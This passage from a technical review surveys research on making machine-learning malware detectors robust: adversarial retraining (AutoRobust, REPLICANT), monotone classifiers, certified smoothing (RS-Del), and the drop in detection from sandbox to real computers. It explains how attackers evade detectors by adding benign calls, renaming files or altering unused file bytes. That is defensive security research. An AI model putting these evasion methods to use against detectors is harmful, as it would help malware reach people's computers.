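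API functions are more dependable evidence under AutoRobust's rules because an attacker can add new ones but can't replace or remove the originals. In the model that identified families, they became the most common kind of entry in the explanations, as one would expect if the training had worked as intended.

The explanations show which kinds of entry supported the model's decisions, but they don't prove that it learned what makes a program malicious. An API function can be as spurious a signal as a file name if it just happens to be common in one malware family. The researchers also collected the explanations during attacks, when the agent had already edited many reports, so some of the shift may reflect changes in the reports as well as in the model.

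### Seven years or 45 hours

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited reports because running every altered program would have taken too long. If *m* is the number of changes in each round and *i* the number of rounds, and each change requires another 150-second run, the total time in hours is

*T* = *m* × *i* × 150 / 3,600

At this rate, 15 rounds of 50,000 to 200,000 changes each would take 31,250 to 125,000 hours, or roughly 3.6 to 14 years. The researchers give an average of seven years on their own equipment. Editing the reports directly took about 45 hours.

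They see this as an advantage for defenders. An attacker has to build a program that works, while a defender only has to produce the report that such a program would generate. The defender can therefore try far more variations in the same time.

That advantage depends on the edited reports being accurate. It also has to be large, because a defender must prepare for many variants, while an attacker needs only one that evades detection.

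The seven-year estimate may be too pessimistic for a large security company, because it seems to assume that programs run one after another. With 1,000 sandboxes working at once, seven years of runs would take less than three days, if developers could divide the search evenly. Lucas and colleagues faced a similar problem with program files. They calculated that one pass through their training data would take about 31 years using their slowest attack at full strength. By stopping each attack early, fixing slow code and running more than 140 processes on 13 servers, they reduced a pass to between one and ten days. In a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues aimed to shorten the process further.

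The weaker attacks still made good training examples. Before training, one attack evaded the raw-byte detector 90% of the time. Training on a single-step version of the attack reduced this to 30%, and training on a ten-step version reduced it to 9%. In the best case, attack success fell to 5%. Training on random changes of the same type helped much less, reducing attack success only to 78%, which agrees with what McAfee and Kaspersky found.

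If running every altered program is too slow, developers could run a sample of the final programs and compare their real reports with the edited reports. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did this only on a small scale. They built a prototype that made the changes while a program ran, and checked by hand that a few programs still behaved correctly.

### What the sandbox test leaves open

Editing reports is less risky here than in *Tarallo*'s experiments on call sequences, because AutoRobust's model ignores order and repetition, so small differences in timing shouldn't matter much. But Avllazagaj and colleagues found that malware also leaves out some of its earlier actions from one week to the next. AutoRobust doesn't allow removals, so it doesn't train the model for entries that disappear, even by chance. The ban on removals also excludes the kind of change that worked best against Microsoft's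 models, which the malware's author might be able to make.

The choice of malware is a more serious limitation. The three families were convenient because they show their harmful behaviour without a network connection. Much other malware waits for instructions from a server or downloads its main component, and would do little in this sandbox. The 13 lists also don't include network traffic.

Having only three families may also have made the defence easier. The original API functions stay in the report whatever the attacker does, so a model could resist the attack well by learning which functions each family always uses. With thousands of families, more of these sets of functions would probably also appear in benign software, and the model would have to either miss some malware or raise false alarms. The experiment can't show how much of the protection would remain with that many families.

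The final test also depends on how well the agent learned. An attack success rate of 0% means that this agent found no evasive reports in the time it had. The researchers prove a theorem about the best possible attacker, but a trained agent may be weaker.

### Changes outside the list

No independent team appears to have repeated the AutoRobust experiment, although the researchers published their code and data. The closest follow-up, *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), is partly by the same researchers. It extended the 15-round cycle and tested it on seven static Android detectors. Its dataset of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 was much broader than AutoRobust's.

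Hardening again worked well, but not perfectly. On average, an attacker with full access to the hardened models succeeded 9.9% of the time, and APG, an attack that the researchers had not used for this training, succeeded 16.3% of the time. Results varied widely among the seven detectors, and APG still evaded one of them 51.2% of the time.

When the researchers trained detectors on APG's examples instead, REPLICANT's attacker evaded them 62.4% of the time. APG always picks the change that helps most at each step, so its examples are rather similar. REPLICANT's agent tries many combinations while it learns, and the researchers save the successful ones throughout. The result supports the idea that variety matters as well as realism.

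In another test, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors on only half of the available changes. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one who could use all the changes succeeded 91.3% of the time. All the changes were realistic, so realism alone did not extend the protection to changes left out of training. A company that uses this defence has to keep looking for new kinds of change and retrain when it finds them.

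*REPLICANT* also reports that hardening made ordinary detection worse, which did not happen with AutoRobust. In the first month after training, hardening lowered the average F1 score on unaltered apps from 80.4% to 74.8%. Over three years without updates, the hardened detectors averaged slightly higher than the originals (29.5% against 26.7%), but both scores are poor, and hardening did little to help the detectors cope with new apps.

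*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly attacking and retraining static Windows malware detectors was effective against adaptive attacks. For each of three malware families, the study used only 500 samples, half of them benign, partly to keep the computation manageable. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how the method would work on a realistic mixture of malware.

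Hardening a model against one kind of change can also make it more vulnerable to another. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite research by Gilmer and Hendrycks on image classifiers as evidence, and give this as one reason for their warning against training on changes that attackers can't make. The direct evidence for malware is weaker. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiment, the worst result after unrealistic training was 75.35%, compared with 76.25% without it. The difference is about ten programs in 1,069, which could easily be chance.

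Lucas and colleagues saw clearer damage when the training changes were too large. One of their attacks adds bytes to the end of a program file. Training on small additions reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 30% and also gave some protection against larger additions. When they included larger additions in training, the detector's true-positive rate on ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the attack became more successful than before. Avoiding false alarms now required a threshold so high that altered malware could easily stay below it.

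Protection can also weaken as developers update a detector. McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened models every month with 400 newly labelled apps to keep up with new software. Over three years, the updates improved ordinary detection but raised an attacker's average success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. When they added a round of attack and retraining to each update, the rate was 0.6% and ordinary detection remained almost as good. The attacker had learned to evade the detectors at the start and never adapted to the updates, so one that adapted would probably succeed more often.

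## What can be proved about a detector's robustness

Even if every attack in a test fails, an attack that nobody tried might succeed. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that no attack of a given kind can work, and have succeeded for attackers who can only add activity and for attackers who can make only a limited number of changes. Detectors with such proofs usually catch a smaller share of ordinary malware, and the proofs don't apply to attackers who can do more than this.

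### Failed attacks and proofs

Let *S*(*x*) again be the set of altered versions that an attacker could make from a malicious program's features *x*. Researchers can test a detector by searching part of this set for a version *x*′ whose score *s*(*x*′) is below the threshold τ. To prove that the detector is robust, they must show that *s*(*x*′) ≥ τ for every *x*′ in the set. They can rarely check each version separately. For example, an attacker who can add any ten of 10,000 possible entries to a sandbox report has about 3 × 10³³ combinations to choose from.

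Defences that rely on tests alone have a poor record. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) recalls that other researchers defeated six of the nine defences due to appear at a 2018 machine-learning conference, months before the conference, and broke another thirteen defences soon afterwards.

### AutoRobust's theorem

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to offer a guarantee for AutoRobust, their method of repeatedly attacking and retraining a detector. The attacker's reward is 1 if the model labels a malicious program's altered report benign before the attacker runs out of moves, and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing the next change, and the best policy has the highest expected reward. According to the theorem, a model is robust with probability *p* to a given set of changes exactly when the best policy's expected reward is 1 − *p*.

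The proof is short. Because the reward is always 0 or 1,

E[*R*] = 0 · P(detected) + 1 · P(evaded) = P(evaded)

The best attacker's expected reward equals its probability of evading the model. The expected reward is therefore 1 − *p* if and only if the model resists that attacker with probability *p*.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the reward. Each reward is either 0 or 1, so the average reward is the share of ones. The theorem holds for any model, hardened or not, but it gives no way to calculate *p* without the best attacker.

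In practice, researchers have only an attacker they trained. If it succeeds at a rate *q*, all they know is that

*q* ≤ 1 − *p*

The measured attack success rate, *q*, is a lower bound on the rate the best attacker could achieve, *p*, but a defender needs an upper bound. When *q* is 0, the inequality *p* ≥ *q* is true for every possible *p*, so it doesn't limit what the best attacker could achieve. AutoRobust's final attack success rate of nearly zero is therefore good evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

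Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can improve a policy step by step if the attacker has enough time to converge. But training can settle on a good policy that isn't the best one. They also argue that if the agent finds no path to evasion, no reachable path exists. An exhaustive search would justify that conclusion, but a trained agent can miss a path.

The probability *p* is the share of malware that has no evasive version within the limit on changes. This follows from the proof's assumption that each change to a report has exactly one result, which means that any given program either has such a version or doesn't. An attacker whose program has one could succeed every time. The assumption also leaves out the variation between real runs of the same program.

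### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A stronger guarantee is possible if the attacker can only add things. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed detectors whose malice score never falls when a feature increases. Write *x* ≤ *x*′ if no feature is smaller in *x*′ than in *x*. A detector is monotone if *x* ≤ *x*′ always implies *s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*x*′). Now suppose it catches *x*, and an attacker who can only increase features turns *x* into *x*′:

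*x* ≤ *x*′, so *s*(*x*′) ≥ *s*(*x*)

*s*(*x*) ≥ τ, so *s*(*x*′) ≥ τ

The detector still catches the program, however much the attacker adds and even if the attacker knows every weight in the model.

Suppose a detector uses three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a threshold of 4. An ordinary model might compute the score 2*a* + 3*b* − *c*, where *c* has a negative weight because it is common in benign programs. A malicious program with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 scores 5, but the attacker can lower the score to 3 by raising *c* to 2. A monotone model can't use negative weights, so its score might be 2*a* + 3*b*. Raising *c* then doesn't change the score, and raising *a* or *b* increases it.

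The example also shows why monotone detectors are less accurate. A benign program with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 5 scores 0 on the ordinary model but 5 on the monotone one, which raises a false alarm. The defender could raise the threshold above 5, but would then miss the malware.

The features have to be monotone too, so that extra activity never lowers any of them. Counts of calls meet this condition, but the share of calls that read files doesn't, because it falls when the program makes other calls. N-grams also fail, because an extra call in the middle of a run breaks it up. Incer and colleagues left out n-grams of API calls partly for this reason, and mutex names and network addresses because attackers can easily change them. They kept all or part of eight of the 13 groups of features they started with, including file, registry and process activity from a sandbox.

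Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, used eight attacks on static Windows detectors to measure how much the choice of features matters. With a standard set of file features, a monotone network resisted the attacks on 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. With 40 features that the attacker could only raise, no attack evaded the monotone network. But its AUC (the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one, which is 50% for guessing) was only 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network with the same features.

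Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector robust to a set of changes is equivalent to a monotone model on suitably transformed features. This has limited practical use, because the transformed feature could be the robust detector's own score. The theorem shows that a monotone version exists if a robust detector does, but developers still have to find one.

### What monotone detectors cost

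Incer and colleagues used about 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014, and tested each detector on scans made after those it was trained on. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call this gap of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. Part of it may come from features they dropped from the monotone detector but kept in the ordinary one.

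Running both kinds of detector and flagging a program if either one did recovered most of the loss. Together, the detectors caught about 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of roughly 1%. The monotone detector caught 56% of malware, and an attacker limited to the assumed changes could not hide those programs. The ordinary detector caught the other 17%, which an attacker might still be able to hide.

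The proof covers only malware that the detector already catches, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch new malware that looks different. A monotone detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first but 44% of that from June 2014, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%.

The most direct evidence for behavioural traces comes from *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018). The Kaspersky team trained monotone networks on 2.9 million sandbox logs and tested them on 1.2 million more. Their system turns each log into a graph that links events to their arguments, then looks for patterns in it. It combines the pattern scores by taking the maximum, which a new pattern can raise but never lower, and the later layers have no negative weights. Adding a line to the log therefore cannot make the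 program look less malicious.

The best monotone model had an AUC of 0.993811, and the ordinary model had 0.999998. This means the monotone model ranks a malicious and a benign log in the wrong order about 6,200 times in a million, compared with twice for the ordinary model. Chistyakov and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so it is hard to tell how much malware a product would miss.

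Monotone models did much better than the ordinary model when they had to classify a program while it was still running. Because a monotone model's score never falls, a detector can stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold. The ordinary model's score went up and down, and many benign programs looked malicious at some point before their benign activity lowered the score. When the researchers used each log's highest score, the ordinary model's AUC fell to 0.511, hardly better than guessing, though they calculated this on only 1,000 logs. The monotone models' results didn't change, because their final score is always their highest.

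Newer designs lose less detection performance when made monotone, at least for static Android detectors. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested five attacks, each of which could add as many as 100 pieces of benign code to an app. None ever evaded its monotone detector, MalSets. The monotone constraint lowered MalSets' F1 score on unaltered apps from 48.1% to 38.4%, a relative loss of 20%, while three older types of detector lost between 23% and 65%. Making only the last layer monotone gave an older neural network no protection, because additions could still lower the values that reached that layer. It is enough for MalSets because MalSets takes the maximum over an app's features, which additions can never lower.

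Much of the loss comes from benign apps that contain every feature of some malicious app. A monotone detector must score such a benign app at least as high as the malicious one, so it can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, this affected 32% of malware. MalSets can process any feature string, which reduced the share to 3%.

Herzog and colleagues also compared MalSets with an unconstrained version that they retrained every month on data including attacked malware. When the attacker altered every malicious app, the unconstrained version's F1 score fell from 48.1% to between 30.3% and 36.7%, depending on the strength of the attack, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%. The monotone constraint therefore raised the F1 score by about two to eight points under attack but lowered it by almost ten points when there was no attack. Given these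 results, a defender who expects few attacks might reasonably choose retraining instead, or run both kinds of detector.

Microsoft added its first monotone models to the Defender ATP antivirus service in late 2018, inspired by Incer and colleagues' research, and later had three in use alongside its ordinary models. It acknowledges that the monotone models catch less malware overall, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. Microsoft gives no false-positive rate or total number of attacks for comparison. The models also seem to work mainly on descriptions of files, so their success is weak evidence of how well monotone models would work on behavioural traces.

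### Replaced and missing activity

The proof for monotone detectors fails if the attacker can lower a feature's value. Incer and colleagues assume that removing a file operation would risk breaking the malware. But some of their detector's features depend on specific file names, which the attacker in AutoRobust can replace. One of the most influential features was whether a program opened a certain text file. Malware that could use a different name for that file would no longer have the feature, and might evade the detector without changing what it does.

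Malware can also lose features by accident, since it often leaves out some of its earlier actions when it runs again. If one of those actions had pushed the score over the threshold, the detector could miss the new run.

A detector can sometimes deal with replacement easily by combining the counts of calls that do the same job, so that swapping one for another makes no difference. Gimenez and colleagues built a network, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It resisted attacks on 96.0% of samples, with an AUC of 93.0%. Its guarantee holds only if the training data includes every kind of effect that the attacker's changes can have on the features, which is hard to know in practice.

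Robustness is harder to prove when an attacker can remove features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes training against both insertions and deletions in PDF files, where deletions often take the attacker little effort. Herzog and colleagues consider the removal of malicious features from malicious programs an open problem. They also note that monotone models don't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

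### Voting on thinned copies

Certified smoothing can cover a limited number of additions, replacements and removals combined. RS-Del, the method of Huang, Marchant and colleagues, makes many copies of a sequence and randomly deletes most of each copy. A model labels each shortened copy, and the detector decides by a vote among these labels.

Let *p*_del be the probability of deleting each element, and μ the probability that the model labels a thinned copy of the malware malicious. Suppose an attacker makes *r* changes. With probability of at least *p*_del^*r*, the random deletion removes every element that the attacker changed, and the remaining copy could equally have come from the original. The attacker can influence only the other cases, so the share of malicious votes is still at least

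μ − (1 − *p*_del^*r*)

The verdict can't change while this is above one half, which is true for any *r* below

ln(1.5 − μ) / ln *p*_del

If the method deletes 99.5% of each copy of a file and 95% of the copies are labelled malicious, no set of up to 119 changes can reverse the verdict. A unanimous vote raises this limit only to 138. The exact share of copies that would be labelled malicious can't be calculated for a long file, so the detector estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, and the detector abstains when the vote is too close.

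Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested RS-Del on the raw bytes of Windows programs. At 99.5% deletion, accuracy on one dataset was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. For 91% of the files, the verdict was correct and certified against any combination of up to 128 byte changes. The median certificate covered 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. On a second dataset, accuracy fell to 86.9% with only 99% deletion.

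The usefulness of such small certificates is debatable. The RS-Del researchers argue that more changes usually mean more work for the attacker, and that 83% of matches from one set of malware signatures depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Gimenez and colleagues reply that the number of changes hardly matters to an attacker whose program still works. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also points out that many attackers can change more than 128 bytes. In RS-Del's tests, four of six attacks went well beyond the certified limit, though smoothing still made most attacks less successful.

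Published certificates of this kind cover files, and none appears to cover behavioural traces. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier certified malware detectors, all of which use file bytes or features of files. The paper's own method also uses static features. It removes a fifth of the feature groups at random and adds noise before each vote.

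RS-Del's proof applies to any sequence, including a list of API calls, but traces may be too short for it to be useful. In *Tarallo*, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector had to add 27 calls on average. With an ordinary majority vote, a certificate against 27 changes requires deleting about 97.5% of the calls, even if the vote is unanimous. That leaves about 25 calls from a trace of 1,000, and three or four from the 140-call windows that Rosenberg and colleagues' detectors used. Differences between runs would also count towards the 27 changes, so the certificate would cover fewer changes by the attacker.

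## Measurements on real computers and the case for varied training data

Proofs and adversarial training deal with changes that an attacker makes on purpose. A detector on a real computer also has to cope with unplanned differences, because the same malware behaves differently on different machines. Kaya and colleagues found that detectors that caught about 95% of malware in a sandbox caught only about 17% on customers' computers, although nobody had altered the malware to fool them. Training on traces from real computers raised the 17% to about 49%. Varied training data therefore addresses a weakness that adversarial training may not fix, but it can't replace adversarial training.

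### A million traces from customers' computers

The endpoint traces came from the collection that Avllazagaj and colleagues had studied earlier. An antivirus company recorded them between January and July 2018 on Windows computers in more than 100 countries during normal use. Kaya and colleagues worked with about a million traces of 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. The company recorded a program only when the earlier stages of its product couldn't classify it as harmful or benign. Every malicious program in the data had therefore got past those stages and infected someone's computer.

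For comparison, the researchers gathered sandbox traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from two commercial sandboxes, one run by the Chinese company Tencent and the other by VirusTotal. They used reports that the sandboxes had made within six months of each program's first appearance rather than running the old programs themselves, because malware often stops working once its servers disappear.

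The three sources log different things, so the researchers kept only the kinds of action that all three record, such as creating files, processes and registry keys. A model trained on Tencent's fuller reports caught 97.8% of malware in Tencent's sandbox, only slightly more than the 95.0% caught by a model trained on the reduced reports. In VirusTotal's sandbox, the model trained on fuller reports caught less malware than the other, 53.4% against 60.7%. The extra detail seems to have helped the model fit Tencent's sandbox more than it helped it recognise malware.

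The researchers trained the models on programs that first appeared before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. Some programs had hundreds of endpoint traces, so the researchers picked one at random from each program's first day, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

### The drop in detection

The table shows the percentage of malware that three kinds of model caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

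| Training traces | Test traces | N-grams | Convolution and attention | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent sandbox | Tencent sandbox | 95.0 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Tencent sandbox | VirusTotal sandbox | 70.4 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Tencent sandbox | Endpoints | 16.7 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| VirusTotal sandbox | Endpoints | 17.3 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5 | 43.5 | 42.8 |

The models' performance fell by at least 20 percentage points even when they moved to another sandbox. Training on both sandboxes hardly helped, and the best model still caught only 17.5% of endpoint malware. The simplest design, which counts pairs of neighbouring tokens, did best on endpoints.

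The gap also appears when a model is trained on endpoint traces and tested on sandbox traces. According to the project page of Kaya, Chen and colleagues, the n-gram model trained this way caught 9.0% of malware in one sandbox and 20.9% in the other. Sandbox traces are therefore not just an easier version of endpoint traces.

These detection rates would be a problem in practice because many of the alarms would be false. The endpoint test set contained about 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs, so a false-positive rate of 1% means about 81 false alarms. A detector that catches 17% of the malware raises about 68 genuine alarms, so most of its alarms are false. If it catches 49.5%, about 70% of its alarms are genuine.

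The true rates may be lower still, because the researchers averaged the 20 models that did best on the test data itself. They had too little endpoint malware to set some aside for choosing the models' settings. A security company might get higher rates, since it could train on far more endpoint traces. The data is from 2018, comes from one company's customers and leaves out network activity. None of this is likely to explain a drop from 95% to 17%, but the exact figures could differ considerably for a current product.

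Malware detectors usually get worse over months or years as new malware appears, a process called concept drift, but here the drop was immediate. Kaya and colleagues tried a standard remedy for drift, in which the detector rejects traces unlike its training data instead of classifying them. When set to reject 15% of sandbox traces, the detector rejected 68% of the malware traces and 46% of the benign traces from endpoints, and it caught only 25.6% of the remaining malware.

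### Harder programs reach the last stage

Part of the drop would occur wherever the programs ran. Static checks settle the easy cases first, so tests on a broad collection of malware include many easy programs that a behavioural detector would never have to judge in real use. A behavioural detector trained only on the remaining programs also has less data to learn from.

To measure the effect of this filtering, the researchers kept the sandbox traces but changed the mixture of malware in the test to match the endpoint data. Detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. Much of the drop came from "generic" malware, which antivirus engines flag but cannot assign to a known family. It made up 23.8% of the endpoint malware but only 4.8% of the sandbox malware, and the sandbox-trained model detected only 38.4% of it even on traces from the same sandbox.

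The benign programs were also harder to classify. A security product couldn't clear them at once, yet their most common publisher was Microsoft. Nearly all of its files were updates for Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. Such updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and the endpoint-trained model gave them scores almost two and a half times the average for benign traces.

### Traces from one sandbox are too alike

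Filtering lowers detection to about 63%, but the sandbox-trained model caught only 16.7% on endpoints. The researchers attribute the rest of the drop mainly to differences in behaviour between environments.

Normalised compression distance measures how different two traces are by how much shorter they become when compressed together. It is close to 0 for nearly identical traces and close to 1 for unrelated ones. For programs from Opera, the browser maker, the average distance between two traces from the same sandbox was 0.05 in one sandbox and 0.07 in the other, while the average between two endpoints was 0.69. For the WannaCry ransomware, the distances were 0.16 and 0.11 in the sandboxes and 0.44 on endpoints. Emotet, which steals banking details, was an exception because its traces varied almost as much in Tencent's sandbox as on endpoints.

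A model trained on nearly identical traces can't learn which parts of a trace will stay the same on other computers. The model's confidence fell as endpoint traces became more distant from the sandbox traces. Its average score for Emotet traces was 90% at a distance of 0.60 but only 60% at 0.75.

Avllazagaj and colleagues describe how this can happen with Ramnit, a worm. On a vulnerable version of Windows 7, Ramnit creates a large number of mutexes while it tries to gain extra privileges. It doesn't need to do this if it already has those privileges or runs on another version of Windows. An analyst who studied it only in a Windows 7 sandbox might write a detection rule based on the mutexes and miss the worm on most computers. In their data, the number of actions a program took varied six times as much across computers for malware as for benign programs, and the number of files created varied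 15 times as much.

Sandboxes also add their own features to the traces. Tencent's appears to have come with Sogou Explorer, a Chinese web browser, already installed. The browser's file name occurred in the traces of 9.0% of the programs run there, all of them malicious. Most belonged to families that attach their code to other programs, so they had infected the browser. The name never appeared in VirusTotal's sandbox, and on endpoints it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. A model could learn to treat the name Sogou as a sure sign of malware, when the real warning sign was that a program had altered another one. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 features of this kind.

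Sandbox evasion causes another error. By earlier estimates, 40% to 80% of malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and may stop early if it is, leaving a short trace. The model therefore learned to treat very short traces as malicious. This works in the sandbox, where most very short traces come from malware, but not on endpoints. About a fifth of endpoint traces have fewer than ten actions, and among these the model caught 15% of malware, compared with 20% overall.

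The researchers also compared malware families that seemed to hide from the sandbox with families that didn't. In the sandbox, the model caught 89.8% of the evasive malware and 83.0% of the rest. On endpoints, it caught 20.4% of the evasive malware and 23.3% of the rest. Only 49 of the evasive programs appeared in the endpoint test, so the endpoint gap is a difference of one or two programs and could be due to chance.

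### Labels that are wrong or disputed

Kaya and colleagues labelled a program malicious if more than five of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged it. The engines disagreed about many programs. Those flagged by between one and 19 engines made up 27.7% of the endpoint test programs and 15.9% of the sandbox ones. Other researchers often exclude such borderline programs. Excluding them here would have raised the endpoint-trained model's detection rate from 49.5% to 66.9%, but a real detector has to classify them too.

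Wrong labels in the training data can raise the scores of harmless programs, as happened with Roblox, a popular game platform. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data counted as malware because enough engines had flagged them, while none of the 29 in the test data did. After training, the model gave harmless Roblox programs an average score of 40%, about the same as it gave the Defender updates.

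Old and new labels agreed for 97% of the 17,000 endpoint training programs, so the researchers consider the overall effect of wrong labels minimal. But only about 500 of the programs were malicious, roughly the same number as had labels that disagreed. These disagreements could therefore affect a large part of what the model learns about malware.

A program's correct label can also be misleading for one of its traces, because malware that fails to start properly may leave a trace with nothing malicious in it. About 2% of WannaCry's endpoint traces contained none of its published signs. The endpoint-trained model still gave these traces an average score of 52%, compared with 13% for benign traces, so it had learned something beyond those signs.

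### Remedies and their modest gains

The researchers tried a separate remedy for each of these problems. For disputed labels, they replaced the choice between 0 and 1 with a soft label that depends on *d*, the number of engines that flagged the program:

*y* = min((*d*/20)^0.75, 1)

Six engines give a label of about 0.41, where the ordinary rule would give 1, so the model is less likely to become confident about a doubtful program. Soft labels raised the endpoint-trained n-gram model's detection rate from 49.5% to 50.6%. The detection rate of the model that combines convolution and attention rose more, from 43.5% to 49.2%, probably because that model is more complex and had fitted the wrong labels more closely.

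They resampled the sandbox training data to correct its mixture of malware families. Giving every family equal weight made detection on endpoints slightly worse, because there were more than 600 families and many family names were unreliable. Matching the proportions seen on endpoints in the training period raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. A company without endpoint traces could estimate these proportions from published reports on current threats.

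For differences between environments, they used invariant learning, which trains a model to treat different traces of the same program alike. The first part of the model turns a trace *x* into a list of numbers, enc(*x*), and the second part turns those numbers into a score. For pairs of traces *x*₁ and *x*₂ from the same program, the researchers added a term to the usual loss:

*L*_total = *L* − α · average of cos(enc(*x*₁), enc(*x*₂))

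The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so representing both traces the same way reduces the model's loss. A browser name that appears in only one sandbox makes the lists differ, which raises the loss, so training pushes the model to ignore it. If the weight α is too large, the model might represent every program identically.

Invariant learning raised the sandbox-trained model's detection rate on endpoints from 20.0% to 21.6%, using pairs of traces from the two sandboxes. It raised the endpoint-trained model's rate from 50.6% to 51.8%, using pairs from different computers. The endpoint-trained model's scores for different traces of a benign program also became much more consistent, with the average standard deviation falling from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points. The spread for malware stayed the same, perhaps because malware behaves too differently from one computer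 to the next or because some of the features that vary are useful.

Together, the remedies raised detection from about 17% to 22% with sandbox training and from about 49% to 52% with endpoint training. The second gain is small enough to doubt, because a detection rate near 50% on 400 malicious programs has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers tested both models on the same programs, which makes the comparison more precise than this suggests, but they also chose α by its results on the test data, which may have inflated the gains.

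The sandbox-trained model improved on endpoints but got much worse in the sandbox. Kaya and colleagues report on their project page that the improved version catches 69.0% of malware in Tencent's sandbox, compared with 93.2% for the original. A developer who tested only in that sandbox would have rejected the version that works better on endpoints.

### How much more data would help

Endpoint traces helped far more than any of these techniques. When Kaya and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half and all of their endpoint programs, detection rose from 35% to 41% to 46%, a gain of five or six percentage points per doubling. If that continued, reaching 95% would take about nine more doublings, or roughly 500 times as many programs. Even this may be too hopeful, because returns usually diminish.

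More traces of the same program improve detection, but the gain beyond four is small. The n-gram model caught 43.0% with one trace per program, 44.8% with two, 49.5% with four and 49.9% with 16. Avllazagaj and colleagues found a similar pattern for detection rules. File names from three computers covered 90% of a program's runs on average, and more than four traces added little. A developer with a limited budget should therefore collect about four traces of each program and spend the rest on other programs.

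Sandbox data is still useful when endpoint traces are scarce. With less than about 30% of the endpoint data, retraining only the last layer of a sandbox-trained model caught 3 to 5 percentage points more malware than training from scratch. With more endpoint data, training from scratch did best.

### Why spurious features should make evasion easier

Kaya and colleagues measured natural variation and did not study attacks, though they expect their models to be vulnerable to them. Their results are still relevant to evasion, because a feature that disappears by chance on another computer is often one that an attacker could change on purpose.

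Suppose a detector adds up evidence and flags any program that scores at least 4. Two versions of it both give a piece of ransomware a score of 6. In version A, encrypting files contributes 5 points and a particular file name contributes 1. In version B, encryption contributes 2 and the name contributes 4. If the ransomware uses a different name, A still gives it 5 points and catches it, while B gives it 2 and misses it. The result is the same whether an attacker changed the name or it changed by accident. A test in which the name never changes can't distinguish the two versions.

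Attackers can also exploit spurious signs of harmlessness. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that if a model learns to associate an irrelevant pattern with a class, an adversary can insert the pattern to cause errors. This is essentially what happened in McAfee's live test, where one kind of harmless call outweighed everything else the program did.

The best evidence from behavioural detection comes from AutoRobust, where the model came to rely less on files as it became harder to evade. Both changes happened during the same training, so the experiment doesn't prove that one caused the other. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the training as a way of asking what could be different about a program without changing its label.

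Researchers have measured more directly how much static detectors rely on irrelevant features. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each byte of a file contributed to the verdicts of two neural networks. In benign files, slack bytes, the unused gaps that a compiler leaves between sections of a program, accounted for 26% of the total relevance in one network and 41% in the other. The program's code accounted for only about half. Since the gaps do nothing, an attacker can alter them without affecting the program. The study covered only 420 files and included no attacks, so it shows an opportunity for evasion but not how often evasion would succeed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection* (Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy, 2024) also treats spurious correlations as a cause of evasion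 and tries to make detectors more robust by reducing the impact of those correlations.

However, this link doesn't always hold. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports an experiment in which adding a spurious feature to a set of images made models *more* accurate under attack, because the feature was still there at test time and helped to separate the classes. The paper calls the example contrived, and it probably carries over poorly to malware, where an attacker can often replace a file name outright. But it shows that a feature irrelevant to the task can still be hard for a particular attack to overcome.

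### Varied data and adversarial training as complements

The two methods train a model on different kinds of change. Let *g*(*e*, *r*) again be the features that program *e* produces in run *r*. Training on several traces of each program reduces the average loss over runs that someone has recorded:

average over *r* of *L*(θ, *g*(*e*, *r*), *y*)

Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst version in *S*(*x*), the set of versions that an attacker could make.

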